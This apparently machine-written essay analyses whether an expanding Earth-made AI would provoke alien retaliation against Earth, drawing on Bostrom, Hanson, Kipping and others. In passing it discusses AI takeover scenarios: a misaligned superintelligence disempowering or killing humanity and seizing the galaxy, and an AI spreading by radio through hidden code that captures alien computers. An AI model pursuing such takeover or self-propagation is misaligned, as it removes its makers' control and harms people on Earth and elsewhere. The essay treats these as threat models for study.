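# Whether an expansionist human-made AI would provoke retaliation against its civilization of origin

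## The question and the argument in outline

Humans may build an AI that spreads through space and takes over whatever it reaches. If older civilizations exist, some might respond in ways that harm Earth as well as the AI. Astronomers, philosophers and writers on AI safety have touched on this possibility, mostly in work on other subjects. Nobody has found a trace of any such civilization, so every argument about what one would do is hypothetical.

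Suppose that an AI developed on Earth sends a handful of probes to the nearest stars. Each probe mines the asteroids it finds, builds copies of itself and sends the copies on. The machines that stay behind take the planets apart to build solar collectors and computers, which serve whatever purpose the AI has. The probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so the first arrives after a little over forty years, and the front passes a star a hundred light years away after a thousand years, plus the time that copying takes. Suppose also that another civilization lives around that star. By then it has watched for some eight centuries as collectors closed around one sun after another and dimmed them, and it can tell from the order that the expansion began in our system. It now has to decide how to respond and whom to act against.

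Engineers call such machines von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the physicist Frank Tipler's scheme, in which a few probes would fill the galaxy in about 300 million years, a small part of its age. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the calculation to the whole universe. In Kipping's model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance per billion years of launching a wave of self-spreading machines. The wave travels outward at a fixed speed, and the galaxies it reaches never again give rise to observers like us. If X is the expected number of waves to have hit a given galaxy by now, including its own, the filled fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−X), which reaches one half when X is 0.69. If waves travel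 at a tenth of the speed of light and launches are possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe, and each launch would have filled about half a million galaxies on average.

Nobody fights back in Kipping's model, but earlier work considered the possibility. In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that unconstrained self-copying probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats this warning as an important objection to probe schemes. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations had built machines to prey on the probes, though Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan which found that these machines would not greatly reduce the number of probes.

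### Why an AI would expand

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in every strategically important ability, from engineering to persuasion. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, but it need not be malicious. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It would dismantle the solar system for metal without any hostility toward the people living there.

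Nearly any goal could replace paperclips in this example. A goal is open-ended if more resources always allow a little more of it, and a careless designer might specify many such goals, including more money, more knowledge, a higher score, or greater certainty that the score is safe. Even an agent with a finite task, such as proving a theorem, could use another star's resources to run more computers that recheck the proof, and the extra territory to keep rivals at a distance. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have use for the same means. Matter and energy are the most general of these means.

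Some goals are exceptions because a limited share of resources can almost fully satisfy them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls these goals resource-satiable and distinguishes them from resource-hungry ones. An AI that values every extra galaxy equally would have no preference between one galaxy for certain and a 1 percent chance of a hundred, because the expected number is the same. Humans would much rather have the sure thing, and Bostrom concludes that human values are quite satiable. An AI with satiable goals gains little from its millionth star system, so it is less likely to expand recklessly, but it might still do so for safety.

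An AI could also expand without ships. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online essay proposing that humans broadcast a warning to the stars, starts from the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would spread as quickly as possible, and that radio would be its fastest route. The AI would transmit a message with a program hidden in it. A civilization that ran the program would install Earth's AI on its own computers and lose control to it. Its first contact with Earth would then be an attack, and the signal would reveal where the attack came from.

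### Misaligned and loyal expansion

An expansionist AI, which some authors call "grabby", spreads through space and converts what it reaches to its own use. It can do this against its makers' wishes or on their instructions.

In the misaligned case, the AI has killed humans or taken all power from them, and the probes serve goals that no human chose. In the loyal case, the AI expands into space because its makers, or some of them, asked it to. *Colonialism in space*, another online essay, cites an example from AI-2027, a widely read scenario of how AI development might go. In that scenario, an AI that its makers have made safer fills the universe with utopian colonies for Americans and their allies. The scenario assumes that nobody else is out there to object.

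An expansionist AI that is friendly to humans and one that is not may look alike from another star, and friendliness to humans would not protect other civilizations. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, counts a wave of expansion by our AI, "whether friendly or not", among the main ways humans could wipe out other civilizations or prevent their appearance.

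Whether the AI is misaligned or loyal makes a large difference to humans. If a misaligned AI has already killed everyone, a strike on Earth would kill no humans. If a loyal AI is expanding for humans' benefit, Earth and its colonies are full of people, and an attacker has some grounds for holding them responsible. Alignment in the narrow sense, getting an AI to pursue its makers' goals, would prevent the misaligned case but not loyal expansion, where the problem is the makers' goals.

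Some cases fall in between, since a misaligned AI might let humans live. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that it might do so out of self-interest if it expects to meet other civilizations or their AIs one day. These humans would have no say over the expansion but would still be exposed to its consequences. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity*, argue that a pre-emptive strike on an expanding civilization is most likely early on, because the civilization becomes harder to destroy as it grows. Most people could still be alive at that point, whatever the AI planned to do to them, but only a power that was already nearby could strike so early.

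### The comforting version of the same assumption

An established power is an older civilization, or its AI, that can act over interstellar distances. A watcher is an established power that already observes Earth, in person or through a probe. Bostrom's much broader term "cosmic host" means the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which could include galactic civilizations, simulation operators or gods. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists and that humans would have reason to respect whatever norms it upholds. The argument about retaliation requires much less, only a single established power in the wrong place.

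People who believe in such powers sometimes take comfort from them. According to the backstop argument, these established powers would stop a rogue AI from Earth at the edge of their territory, which would limit the damage to the cosmos however badly things went on Earth.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* begins, like a backstop argument, with the claim that any hidden watchers would probably not stand by while humans built a machine able to consume the whole galaxy. The essay leaves open whether they would prevent it peacefully or by annihilating us. Annihilation would still satisfy the backstop argument, since the cosmos beyond Earth would be safe.

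Turchin also considers both possibilities. If Earth lies in a "space zoo", a region that aliens protect for ethical, scientific or recreational reasons, human survival becomes more likely, because the aliens would probably prevent some catastrophes. But an alien AI hiding near Earth would also have to stop humans from creating a self-improving AI, for its own protection, and it might be waiting for humanity to cross some unknown threshold before it attacks. Turchin cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, who found hidden attackers unlikely because humans are still here and nobody has observed wars between probes. This is fair evidence against machines that would attack any civilization as soon as they found it, but much weaker evidence against machines that would act only against a superintelligence, because Earth has not yet built one.

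The hopeful reading and the worrying one therefore both require powers that are able and willing to intervene, but they differ on who the intervention would harm.

### The six premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Established powers exist within reach of Earth or of the AI's expansion.
2. They would notice the expansion and trace it to its origin.
3. They would have reason to act against it.
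4. They could act at a risk they accept.
5. The harm would fall on Earth or on its successors, meaning later humans, their colonies and any AI that carries on human interests.
6. Something that humans value would still be there to lose.

If these premises are true, an AI's makers have an added prudential reason, meaning one based on their own interests, to avoid misalignment and aggressive expansion. This reason would apply even to a completely selfish civilization. Whether it is wrong to take resources that others need or might one day need is a separate, moral question. The premises need not be certain, because even a small chance of a very large loss is a reason for caution, though it may be a weak one.

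Astronomy and physics bear directly on whether established powers exist and whether they could see and trace an expansion. Kipping's result shows how much space one aggressive launch would consume. By the same reasoning, aggressive expanders must be extremely rare, or one would very probably have overrun this region already. Any established power within reach has presumably held back from filling the sky or has expanded quietly. However, Kipping also points out that observers like us can arise only where no wave of expansion has passed, so we can infer little from our existence alone about how full the rest of the universe is.

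Watchers are the special case for which there is a numerical estimate. Vinding (2023), in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*, begins with a 1 percent prior probability that advanced aliens are present around Earth. If they are, Vinding gives a 10 percent chance that we would see no trace of them; if they are not, a 98 percent chance that we would see nothing truly unusual. For someone who thinks that nobody has seen anything unusual, Bayes' rule then yields 0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98), or about one in a thousand. Vinding doubts that nobody has, and finds some UFO reports hard to explain. The result depends heavily on the prior, which is a personal judgement. Vinding considers even one in a thousand high enough to be worth thinking through, but rates the practical implications as mostly weak to modest.

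Whether these powers would have reason to act is a question of motive, which astronomical observation can't settle. Whether they could act at an acceptable risk is a question of both capability and motive, because it depends on their technology and on how much danger they would tolerate. Baum and colleagues argue that humans would almost certainly lose a fight with any civilization able to reach them, because human technology is so young. That is true of humanity as it is now, but a superintelligence that controlled a few thousand star systems would be a far more dangerous opponent, and a power that waited for proof of bad intentions might end up facing one.

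Where the harm falls depends partly on physics and partly on what the attacker chooses to target. An attacker might destroy the probes and leave the Sun's planets alone. The last premise is about value. Someone who cares only about living humans will say that Earth has nothing left to lose once they are all dead. Someone who also values the biosphere, or a machine that carries on human interests, will disagree.

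The argument requires all six steps to hold, so its probability is the product of theirs, each conditional on the earlier steps. Even odds on all six would give 1 in 64. Using Vinding's one in a thousand for the first step and even odds for the other five would give 1 in 32,000. The even odds are arbitrary, and more distant powers would add something to the total, but the calculation illustrates how quickly six uncertain steps shrink a probability.

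An assumption that strengthens one step of the argument can weaken another. The more powerful the established powers are, the more plausible it is that they would notice the expansion and could act safely, but also that they could halt the probes without harming Earth. The argument's weakest point depends on the kind of expansion. With a loyal AI, humanity clearly still has a great deal to lose, and the main doubts are whether other civilizations exist and would strike. A misaligned AI that has killed its makers may give other civilizations every reason to act, but by then there may be nobody on Earth for them to harm.

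## What other civilizations might do about an expanding AI, and why

An established power that sees an AI spreading toward it could do nothing, refuse to deal with the AI, destroy the probes that enter its territory, strike the system that the probes came from, or attack Earth. Its choice would depend on what it wanted. Writers on the subject have suggested that it might want to uphold a shared norm, protect weaker civilizations, defend itself against self-copying machines, or enforce its own ban on expansion.

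### Four kinds of response

Punishment is harm that a power imposes because of what the AI or its makers have done, to repay it or to deter others. It presupposes that somebody has broken a standard. Usually that would be a norm that several civilizations share, although a single strong power could also punish breaches of its own rules. Punishment can deter other civilizations only if they see the harm and connect it with the offence, and across interstellar distances they might see it only centuries later.

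A preventive strike aims to stop a danger before it grows. It works best early, ideally before the first probe leaves, if the attacker is close enough to know what the target is building. The attacker only has to believe that the target will become dangerous, so a strike doesn't require a shared norm or any wrongdoing by the target. That belief may be false, and an attacker could strike a civilization for building a machine it never meant to release.

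Containment halts the AI's expansion and leaves its civilization of origin alone. Another civilization starts containing the AI when the AI's probes reach something that civilization wants to keep, and continues for as long as the probes keep coming. Containment doesn't require a shared norm either, since two neighbours could each hold back the same AI without having heard of each other.

Exclusion means refusing trade, agreements or membership. It can begin at first contact and continue indefinitely. A single civilization can refuse to trade for its own reasons, but a club needs agreed conditions of entry. Baum and colleagues discuss the "Galactic Club", an old idea of a society of intelligent civilizations, and imagine that its members might welcome humanity only after we had completed required tasks, which could be beyond our abilities. An excluded AI could lose a great deal if it wants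 knowledge or allies, but would lose little if it wants only matter and energy.

These categories are easiest to tell apart by comparing different responses to the same expansion. Suppose a swarm of probes from Earth reaches the edge of another civilization's territory. If that civilization destroys every probe that crosses the border and does nothing more, its response is containment. The AI keeps the star systems it already has, and the Sun's planets are untouched.

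Suppose that the power destroys the solar system instead. If Earth is still launching probes and the attacker wants to cut off the supply, this is a preventive strike. If the attacker knows the launches ended long ago, the strike can only be punishment. Self-copying probes don't need their home system once they have left it, so destroying the solar system would not stop a swarm that was already copying itself elsewhere, and the attacker would still have to fight it at the border. A late strike on the origin therefore makes sense mainly as punishment, or to guard against further launches and better weapons.

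Distance makes it hard to separate punishment from prevention. A power a hundred light years away sees Earth as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. It can't know whether the launches will have stopped by then, and it may want both to punish and to prevent. The people attacked would suffer the same harm either way, but the motive affects what could have protected them. A punisher that judged accurately would spare them if they hadn't committed the offence. A preventive attacker might strike even if they had done nothing yet, so they would need to give it convincing evidence that they were harmless.

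### Upholding a shared norm

Cosmic norms are standards of conduct that the cosmic host might uphold. Several agents recognize such a norm, and each expects the others to comply. It lasts because they enforce it on one another or hold back in return for the others' restraint. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing is domination rather than a norm in this sense.

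When ten civilizations follow a rule of leaving one another's stars alone, the rule binds them all, and a newcomer gains its protection along with its limits. But a single powerful civilization that forbids nine weaker ones to expand may be exempt from its own rule and can change it whenever it likes. The weaker civilizations then have a self-interested reason to obey, but much less of a moral one.

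Norms are also hard to maintain between stars. A civilization that sends a question to another a thousand light years away must wait two thousand years for an answer, and nobody can easily check what happens deep inside another civilization's territory. The norms most likely to survive are simple ones that outsiders can verify. A rule against taking a neighbour's star system would be simpler and easier to verify than a rule about how a civilization treats its own machines.

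Bostrom gives the fullest account of why humans should care about such norms. The prudential reason is that what happens to us, or to things we value, may depend on whether we conform. There are also several possible moral reasons. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality consists of. They might instead create duties of deference, like the duty of a train passenger to leave the window of a sleeping compartment open when everyone else there has asked for it, even if the passenger is strong enough to close it. Or, if moral truths don't depend on anyone's agreement, older and far more capable minds would probably know them better than humans do.

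Only the prudential reason involves anything like a threat, and Bostrom leaves it vague, referring to "consequences for ourselves or our interests" without predicting an attack on Earth. He describes mostly indirect mechanisms. A host could shape events in places it controls and we care about, and base its conduct there on its model of how we behave. A civilization could also come within the host's reach later, through physical contact or by building a superintelligence that joins the host. A host using these methods could reward cooperation or withhold help without attacking anyone, which is closer to exclusion than to war.

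Bostrom recommends that any superintelligence we build become a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms as its abilities grow. Such an AI would cooperate broadly and avoid pressing its own claims too hard. The norms might let it use part of the resources it controls for its own purposes, but the wider order, not its own idea of fairness, would determine how much influence it deserved. An AI that expanded on humanity's behalf could fail this standard as easily as a misaligned one. Bostrom writes that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other Earth-born beings may be "objectionable and unwise".

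The host's attitude would depend on the kind of AI that emerged. An AI fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. One that was merely cooperative could still be a valuable trading partner and help maintain the cosmic order. An antagonistic or quarrelsome one "may be undesirable", but Bostrom doesn't say what the host would do about it. His general view is that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because a well-behaved one would extend the host's influence into a region it might not otherwise reach. That would give the host a reason not to launch a preventive strike on AI development as such.

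Bostrom thinks a new AI's cooperativeness probably matters more to the host than the content of its goals. Cooperativeness depends partly on the AI's decision theory (how it makes choices, including how it accounts for other agents' choices) and partly on how much it wants. An AI with resource-satiable goals, which one galaxy could almost fully satisfy, gives up little by promising to leave the next galaxy alone and gains little by breaking the promise. An AI that values every galaxy equally would permanently lose out by accepting any border. Bostrom adds that it could be technically easier to build an AI with highly satiable goals than one fully aligned with what humans want. Other civilizations might therefore tolerate an imperfectly aligned AI but not one that faithfully served ambitious humans.

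Bostrom's argument rests on a chain of assumptions, in which each depends on the ones before:

1. Advanced civilizations are rational in some sense that we would recognize.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of these preferences bind us morally or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

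To retaliate, a power needs to care about what we do and be willing to act. It doesn't need moral authority over us or rules that we can discover. It could punish a civilization for breaking a rule that nobody there could have known. Such a punishment could deter only civilizations that watched it happen, because the people punished had no chance to avoid it.

The host may also be badly divided. Bostrom describes a range of possibilities, from members who work against one another to a fully unified host. An expanding AI that met a divided host might find allies in it, or get past rivals who were busy watching each other. Bostrom partly answers this by suggesting that even enemies may want a common norm, just as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting. But such an arbitrator would be very hard to create when messages take centuries to arrive.

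A unified host also might not oppose a misaligned AI, because the host might itself consist of misaligned AIs. If alignment failures everywhere tend to produce AIs with the same goal, the host might prefer that humans fail too, since that would add another AI working toward that goal, even if that AI used a lot of resources. If failures produce several competing goals, Bostrom expects the host to prefer that humans solve alignment. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so we can't infer from a host's existence alone whether it would oppose a misaligned AI.

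There may be no norm against expansion. Bostrom lists ways a cosmic order might distribute influence, including one vote per civilization, extra votes for older civilizations, and one vote per joule of free energy. Under the last scheme, civilizations would ordinarily gain influence by taking over empty star systems. A norm against seizing what others hold seems easier to justify than one against using unclaimed stars. An expansionist AI might break only the first norm, or neither, for a very long time.

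### Protecting other civilizations

A power might act for the sake of others even if no norm existed. Baum and colleagues divide extraterrestrials into selfish civilizations, which value only their own lives and welfare, and universalist ones, which value certain things, such as lives, happiness, ecosystems or civilizations, equally wherever they occur. A universalist could still harm us if it decided that doing so would produce more of what it values. Universalism sounds peaceful because humans are so alike that conflict usually makes nearly everyone worse off, but this may not be true between very different species.

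The case closest to an expansionist AI involves universalists who value civilizations. They would normally want ours to survive. If they believed our growth would destroy other civilizations, they would prefer us to change course, but they might destroy us to protect the others if they doubted we could change.

Suppose that an expanding civilization has a probability p of wiping out n others, and that every civilization counts equally. If the guardian does nothing, the expected number of survivors is 1 + n(1 − p). If it destroys the expanding civilization, the number is n. Striking therefore saves more civilizations on average than doing nothing whenever np is greater than 1. With ten vulnerable neighbours, a probability just above 10 percent is enough. But successful containment saves all n + 1, which is better than either, so a universalist guardian should destroy the civilization of origin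 only if it thinks containment is too likely to fail.

Baum and colleagues also consider what such guardians might already have noticed. Human activity is changing the composition of Earth's atmosphere, and therefore the spectrum of light that a distant telescope would receive from it. A civilization that sees environmental damage as a sign of reckless growth might be able to detect it about now. Baum and colleagues advise against including evidence of the damage in messages sent into space, but also against denying it, since the recipients might know we were lying. They say the likelihood of an attack on these grounds is difficult to estimate, but the possibility should give us pause.

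Some people argue, on behalf of ecosystems, that humanity should disappear or become much smaller, and their view has been cited as a precedent. It shows that a member of a species can reach such a conclusion, but it is weak evidence about what a whole civilization would do. Very few of the people who hold this view have tried to act on it.

It is also unclear whom the guardians would be protecting. If only one in many galaxies has a civilization, a swarm could cross the Milky Way without meeting anyone. A universalist who counted only existing civilizations would then have little reason to interfere. One who also counted civilizations that might evolve later would have a strong reason, because the kind of wave Kipping models leaves no room for new observers in the galaxies it fills. Human philosophers disagree about whether we owe anything to merely possible beings, and we have no reason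 to assume that extraterrestrials have concluded that they owe such beings anything.

A civilization that cares about others may not oppose expansion. A universalist that wanted as many lives as possible might fill the galaxy itself, and might take our resources because it could support more lives with them. Selfish expanders could behave much the same way. Baum and colleagues describe a selfish civilization that spreads as fast as it sustainably can. It would probably consume Earth's resources and destroy humans who got in its way. It would fight an AI from Earth as a competitor for the same stars, but it would have been a danger to us even if we had never built one.

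### Self-defence against replicating machines

The worry about self-copying probes entered the scientific debate through Tipler's argument that extraterrestrials don't exist. He reasoned that any advanced civilization would send such probes and that they would have reached us by now, so their absence means nobody else is out there. Sagan and Newman's 1983 warning was part of their reply, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarizes their argument that self-reproducing probes would endanger their creators as well as every species they met, so a civilization able to build them would see that doing so was suicidal.

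Sagan and Newman relied on the speed of exponential growth. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their claim that a single unchecked probe could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. Turning a thousand-tonne machine into the mass of the Galaxy's stars takes about 117 doublings, so one doubling every 17,000 years would be enough. In practice, growth could not stay exponential, because probes would use up nearby material and have to travel further and further for more. Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster replication than Tipler did, and elsewhere in the same reply, according to Kipping, they suggested that real expansion would look more like slow diffusion.

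Even if the mathematics is right, this argument is about what a prudent civilization would refuse to build, and attacking another civilization for building it is a further step. The argument does lend that step some support, because extraterrestrial species are unlikely to all behave alike, and one careless civilization would be enough to fill the Galaxy. A reader of the 2012 article made a related point about humans, who built nuclear weapons in enormous numbers despite knowing what they could do. If civilizations can't be relied on to restrain themselves, one that fears the machines also has to stop those built by others. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilizations had done this by building hunters to prey on the probes.

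Kipping describes these hunters as targeting the machines, which makes them a form of containment. In comments on a Centauri Dreams article, readers have imagined attacks on the machines' makers as well. One wrote that a species willing to populate the Galaxy with self-replicating probes would be so irresponsible that its neighbours would exterminate it, "and rightly so". Another imagined a civilization that finds a harmless probe, decides that mutation will eventually make it deadly, and sends out machines to destroy both the probes and whoever made them. These comments have little authority, but the second directly describes how fear of replicators could lead to an attack on the civilization that built them.

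It also has an obvious flaw. The hunters would need to be numerous to find probes across a galaxy, and the practical way to make that many is to let them copy themselves, which would expose them to the same mutations. The reader's answer was to give the hunters a very slow mutation rate, but anyone who trusts that solution should also trust it in ordinary probes.

Engineers may be able to control replication well. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that Tipler had already conceded the danger of mutation and proposed restrictions against it. A probe could calculate a checksum, a number that changes when its instructions change, and any copy with the wrong number would fail to start. Ordinary computer memory leaks charge and has to be refreshed continually, yet uncorrected errors are extremely rare. In effect, Sagan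 and Newman doubt that such methods are safe enough when a single failure could consume a galaxy.

As another safeguard, a builder could limit how many times its probes can double. A biologist commenting on the 2012 article noted that most human cells have such a limit, typically about forty doublings. Forty doublings of one probe would produce about a trillion, or several for every star in the Galaxy. That would be enough for complete exploration, but about seventy-seven doublings short of consuming the stars.

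Safeguards of this kind address the fear of accidents but do much less about an expansionist AI, whose probes consume what they reach because the AI wants them to. A neighbour also can't inspect a checksum from several light years away, and might not believe the AI's description of it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that a strategic AI would regard uncontrolled replication as a major risk and keep its own copying slow and open to audit. If established powers behave like that, a fast and secretive swarm would stand out, and they would have some reason to assume the worst. Self-defence is a stronger motive than norms or universal concern because it requires only that the defender want to survive. By itself, however, it is a reason to destroy the machines, and a reason to attack their home only while the home can still produce more.

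### Enforcing a ban on expansion

Sagan and Newman also considered that probes might have bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. This practice would protect inhabited systems and leave the rest open to expansion. The economist Robin Hanson has described a much stricter arrangement, in which one old civilization forbids all large-scale expansion and watches Earth to make sure humans comply.

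Hanson developed the idea while asking whether some UFO reports could involve aliens without contradicting the rest of science. *UFOs*, an essay for general readers on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, presents the story as one that "isn't crazy", not as fact. The story has to explain why advanced aliens would be here when the universe looks empty. Hanson suggests that life began on a rare planet, called Eden, and that a rock carried it to the cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed. The stars then drifted apart. In this story, a civilization arose around one of them millions of years before ours, searched for the other stars from the cluster and came here to wait.

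Those aliens could have rebuilt the galaxy long ago but have not, so Hanson infers that they have a rule against it. In a more detailed version on Overcoming Bias, he suggests a political motive. A world government can control one star system fairly easily because messages travel quickly and weapons can reach almost anything. Self-sufficient colonies at other stars could grow as fast as the home system, escape its laws and threaten its rulers' position. Banning colonies is the simplest way to prevent this, and environmental or anti-colonial ideals may add support for the ban. Hanson adds that such governments might also ban advanced AI, in which case humans could break the rules long before any probe left Earth.

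Hanson infers that the supposed enforcers would rather persuade than attack, because destroying humanity would be the simplest way to keep it at home and they haven't done so. In his account, they show themselves briefly and impressively, hoping that humans will see them as high-status members of the group and copy their restraint. *Explaining All the Weird UFO Aliens*, published on Overcoming Bias, supposes that they have a "stick plan in reserve" in case enough humans defy the rule. The political version of the story puts weapons in hidden orbits around Earth. Local officials with little discretion watch over them for a government that has grown rigid over millions of years. These officials may not understand our communications and have no effective way to explain their rules to us.

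This is domination rather than a norm. Hanson supposes that the nearest other advanced aliens may be a million galaxies away, so no community of equals enforces the rule, and humans had no part in making it. The threat to Earth is also more direct than any in Bostrom, because the weapons are already in place and are meant to stop an expansion from starting.

Hanson also put numbers on the story. Overcoming Bias' *On UFO As Aliens Priors* breaks it into four steps and gives each at least a 10 percent chance, assuming the previous ones:

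- Earth received life from elsewhere while the Sun was still in its stellar nursery.
- A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilization long before now.
- That civilization doesn't expand, wants to stop its siblings from expanding, and travelled here to enforce this.
- While waiting, it causes or allows encounters like those in UFO reports.

Multiplying Hanson's four probabilities, each at least 10 percent, gives at least 1 in 10,000, before considering any particular sighting. An enforcer could watch without being seen, so it doesn't need the last step. Dropping that step raises the minimum to 1 in 1,000. Both minimums depend on the 10 percent figures, which are one person's judgement and aren't based on observations of alien societies.

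A reader of the essay objected to those figures, arguing that ignorance of alien goals doesn't justify assigning a middling probability to one very specific plan. Because countless plans are possible, the reader said, ignorance should spread the probability thinly across them. Hanson replied that human societies often do things that seem to defeat their own purposes, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would avoid. That is a reason not to rule the plan out, but it falls well short of justifying a probability of one in ten.

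The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that aliens who wanted to change our opinions could simply rewrite our brains, and that even if they only wanted status, they could find a better way to get it than generating disreputable UFO stories. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* answers that Hanson's account is only one of many conjectures about why alien craft might occasionally be visible, and not necessarily the most plausible.

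Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the story of the shy visitors than against the idea of a ban. If the enforcers of a ban stayed completely hidden, there would be no odd behaviour to explain. But UFO reports would then be no evidence for them, and the only evidence left would be the empty sky. As Robert Freitas noted in 1983, in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, the lack of visible engineering rules out only civilizations that exploit the galaxy conspicuously. Millions of quieter ones could exist without our seeing them. We would expect an empty sky under a strictly enforced ban, but also if many civilizations had independently chosen to stay small, or if nobody were there.

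## Who could respond, and how soon

The enforcers in Hanson's story keep their weapons in orbit around Earth and could use them within hours. A power anywhere else can't learn about the AI until light from the event reaches it, and its weapons then have to cross the same distance. An AI can spread a long way in that time. The possible responders are watchers already near the Sun, civilizations elsewhere in the Milky Way, expanding civilizations in other galaxies, and powers with no ordinary physical route to Earth, such as the operators of a simulation, if we live in one.

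### Warning times and strike times

Suppose that an AI launches its first probes from Earth and that the front of its expansion then moves outward at a steady speed v. A civilization at distance d sees the launch after a time d/c, where c is the speed of light. The front arrives after d/v. The warning time is the difference:

warning time = d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c)

A civilization 200 light years away would see the launch after 200 years and meet a front moving at 0.9c after 222, so it would have about 22 years to prepare. At the same speed, a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would have about 280,000 years. A comment under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* uses this figure to argue that a civilization there could build up its defences in time. Slower fronts give much more warning. At 0.1c, the civilization 200 light years away would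 have 1,800 years. A front moving at the speed of light, such as an AI spreading by radio, gives no warning.

The formula assumes that the launch is visible, but a civilization 200 light years away would have trouble spotting a few small probes leaving the solar system. The first unmistakable sign might be a star dimming as machines enclose it. If enclosing a star takes more than about 22 years, a front moving at 0.9c reaches the civilization before anyone there sees a star go dim.

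Hitting back at Earth takes longer still. The civilization sees the launch after d/c, and a weapon limited by the speed of light needs at least another d/c to reach Earth, so a strike launched on sight lands at least 2d/c after the probes left. The front reaches the striker after d/v, which is before the strike lands if d/v < 2d/c, or v > c/2. The distance cancels out, so this holds for a striker in Andromeda as well as a nearby one. In the 200-light-year case, the strike lands in year 400 at the earliest, some 178 years after a front moving at 0.9c has passed the striker. By then the AI's territory extends 360 light years from Earth.

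Real weapons would be slower than light. If they travel at speed w, the strike lands after a time d/c + d/w. If the weapons are no faster than the AI's probes (w ≤ v), this is later than d/v, so the front reaches the striker before its strike lands, however slowly the front moves. To land a strike before the front arrives, the striker needs weapons faster than about 0.11c against probes moving at 0.1c, and faster than about 0.67c against probes moving at 0.4c.

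Outrunning the expansion front is also much easier than striking before the AI reaches another star. Probes travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, after 4.2/v years. To land a strike before then, a striker must be within 2.1/v light years of Earth. If the probes travel at 0.1c, the limit is 21 light years, a region with roughly ninety star systems. At 0.9c, it is 2.3 light years, and no other star is that close. Only a watcher, or a power with an outpost very near the Solar System, can act on the origin before the AI has spread.

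A striker could gain time by reacting to signs that appear before the AI launches its first probes. If it responded to radio signals or industrial pollution from a century before the launch, a strike at close to light speed could start from almost 50 light years away and still arrive before the AI left. But the striker would then be attacking a civilization that had not yet built the machine. Korhonen (2013) compares interstellar conflict with nuclear deterrence in *MAD with aliens?* and adds that if attackers responded to signs as early as life itself, it would be hard to explain why humans are still here.

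Very fast travel does not help either. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) repeats Sagan's calculation that travellers who accelerated steadily at one Earth gravity could reach the centre of the galaxy in 21 years of their own time, but tens of thousands of years would pass on Earth before they returned. Reiss and Feng also imagine civilizations that settle close to giant black holes, where time runs slowly, and calculate that humans could tolerate a slowdown of about a hundredfold near the one at the centre of the Milky Way. A civilization there, some 26,000 light years from us, would have about 2,900 years of warning of a front moving at 0.9c by distant clocks, but only about 29 years by its own.

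### Watchers near the Sun

A watcher already in the solar system would face almost none of these delays. Light from Earth reaches the Moon in a little over a second and the asteroid belt in well under an hour. Even a projectile moving at 30 kilometres per second, about Earth's orbital speed, would arrive from the belt within months.

A watcher could therefore act before anything left Earth, and it would have more options than a distant power. A machine in Earth orbit could destroy a launch site or a group of data centres, interfere with the AI's computers, shoot down the first probes as they left, or devastate the planet.

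However, if the watcher asked a home 200 light years away for instructions, it would wait 400 years for an answer and lose its advantage. To act in time, it would need to carry its orders with it or have the authority to decide for itself. Its builders may have written those orders millions of years before humans existed, without knowing what would evolve here.

Such a machine has had ample time to arrive. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible traces of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. Slower travellers would also have had opportunities, because another star passes within a light year of the Sun about once every 100,000 years.

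This needn't take much energy either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a ten-kilogram probe moving at 0.01c, which has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. By launching one a year, a civilization could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years.

So far nobody has found a probe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* counts this as evidence that no old civilization with such abilities arose within reach of us. The evidence would be stronger if people had searched more thoroughly. According to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025), astronomers searched near Earth with optical telescopes in the early 1980s without success, and searching for nearby objects remains the least pursued approach in the field, largely because it often requires expensive space missions.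 Vidal and colleagues therefore argue that we can't conclude from the lack of finds that there are no probes. They add that even on Earth, artefacts more than about four million years old are unlikely to be found.

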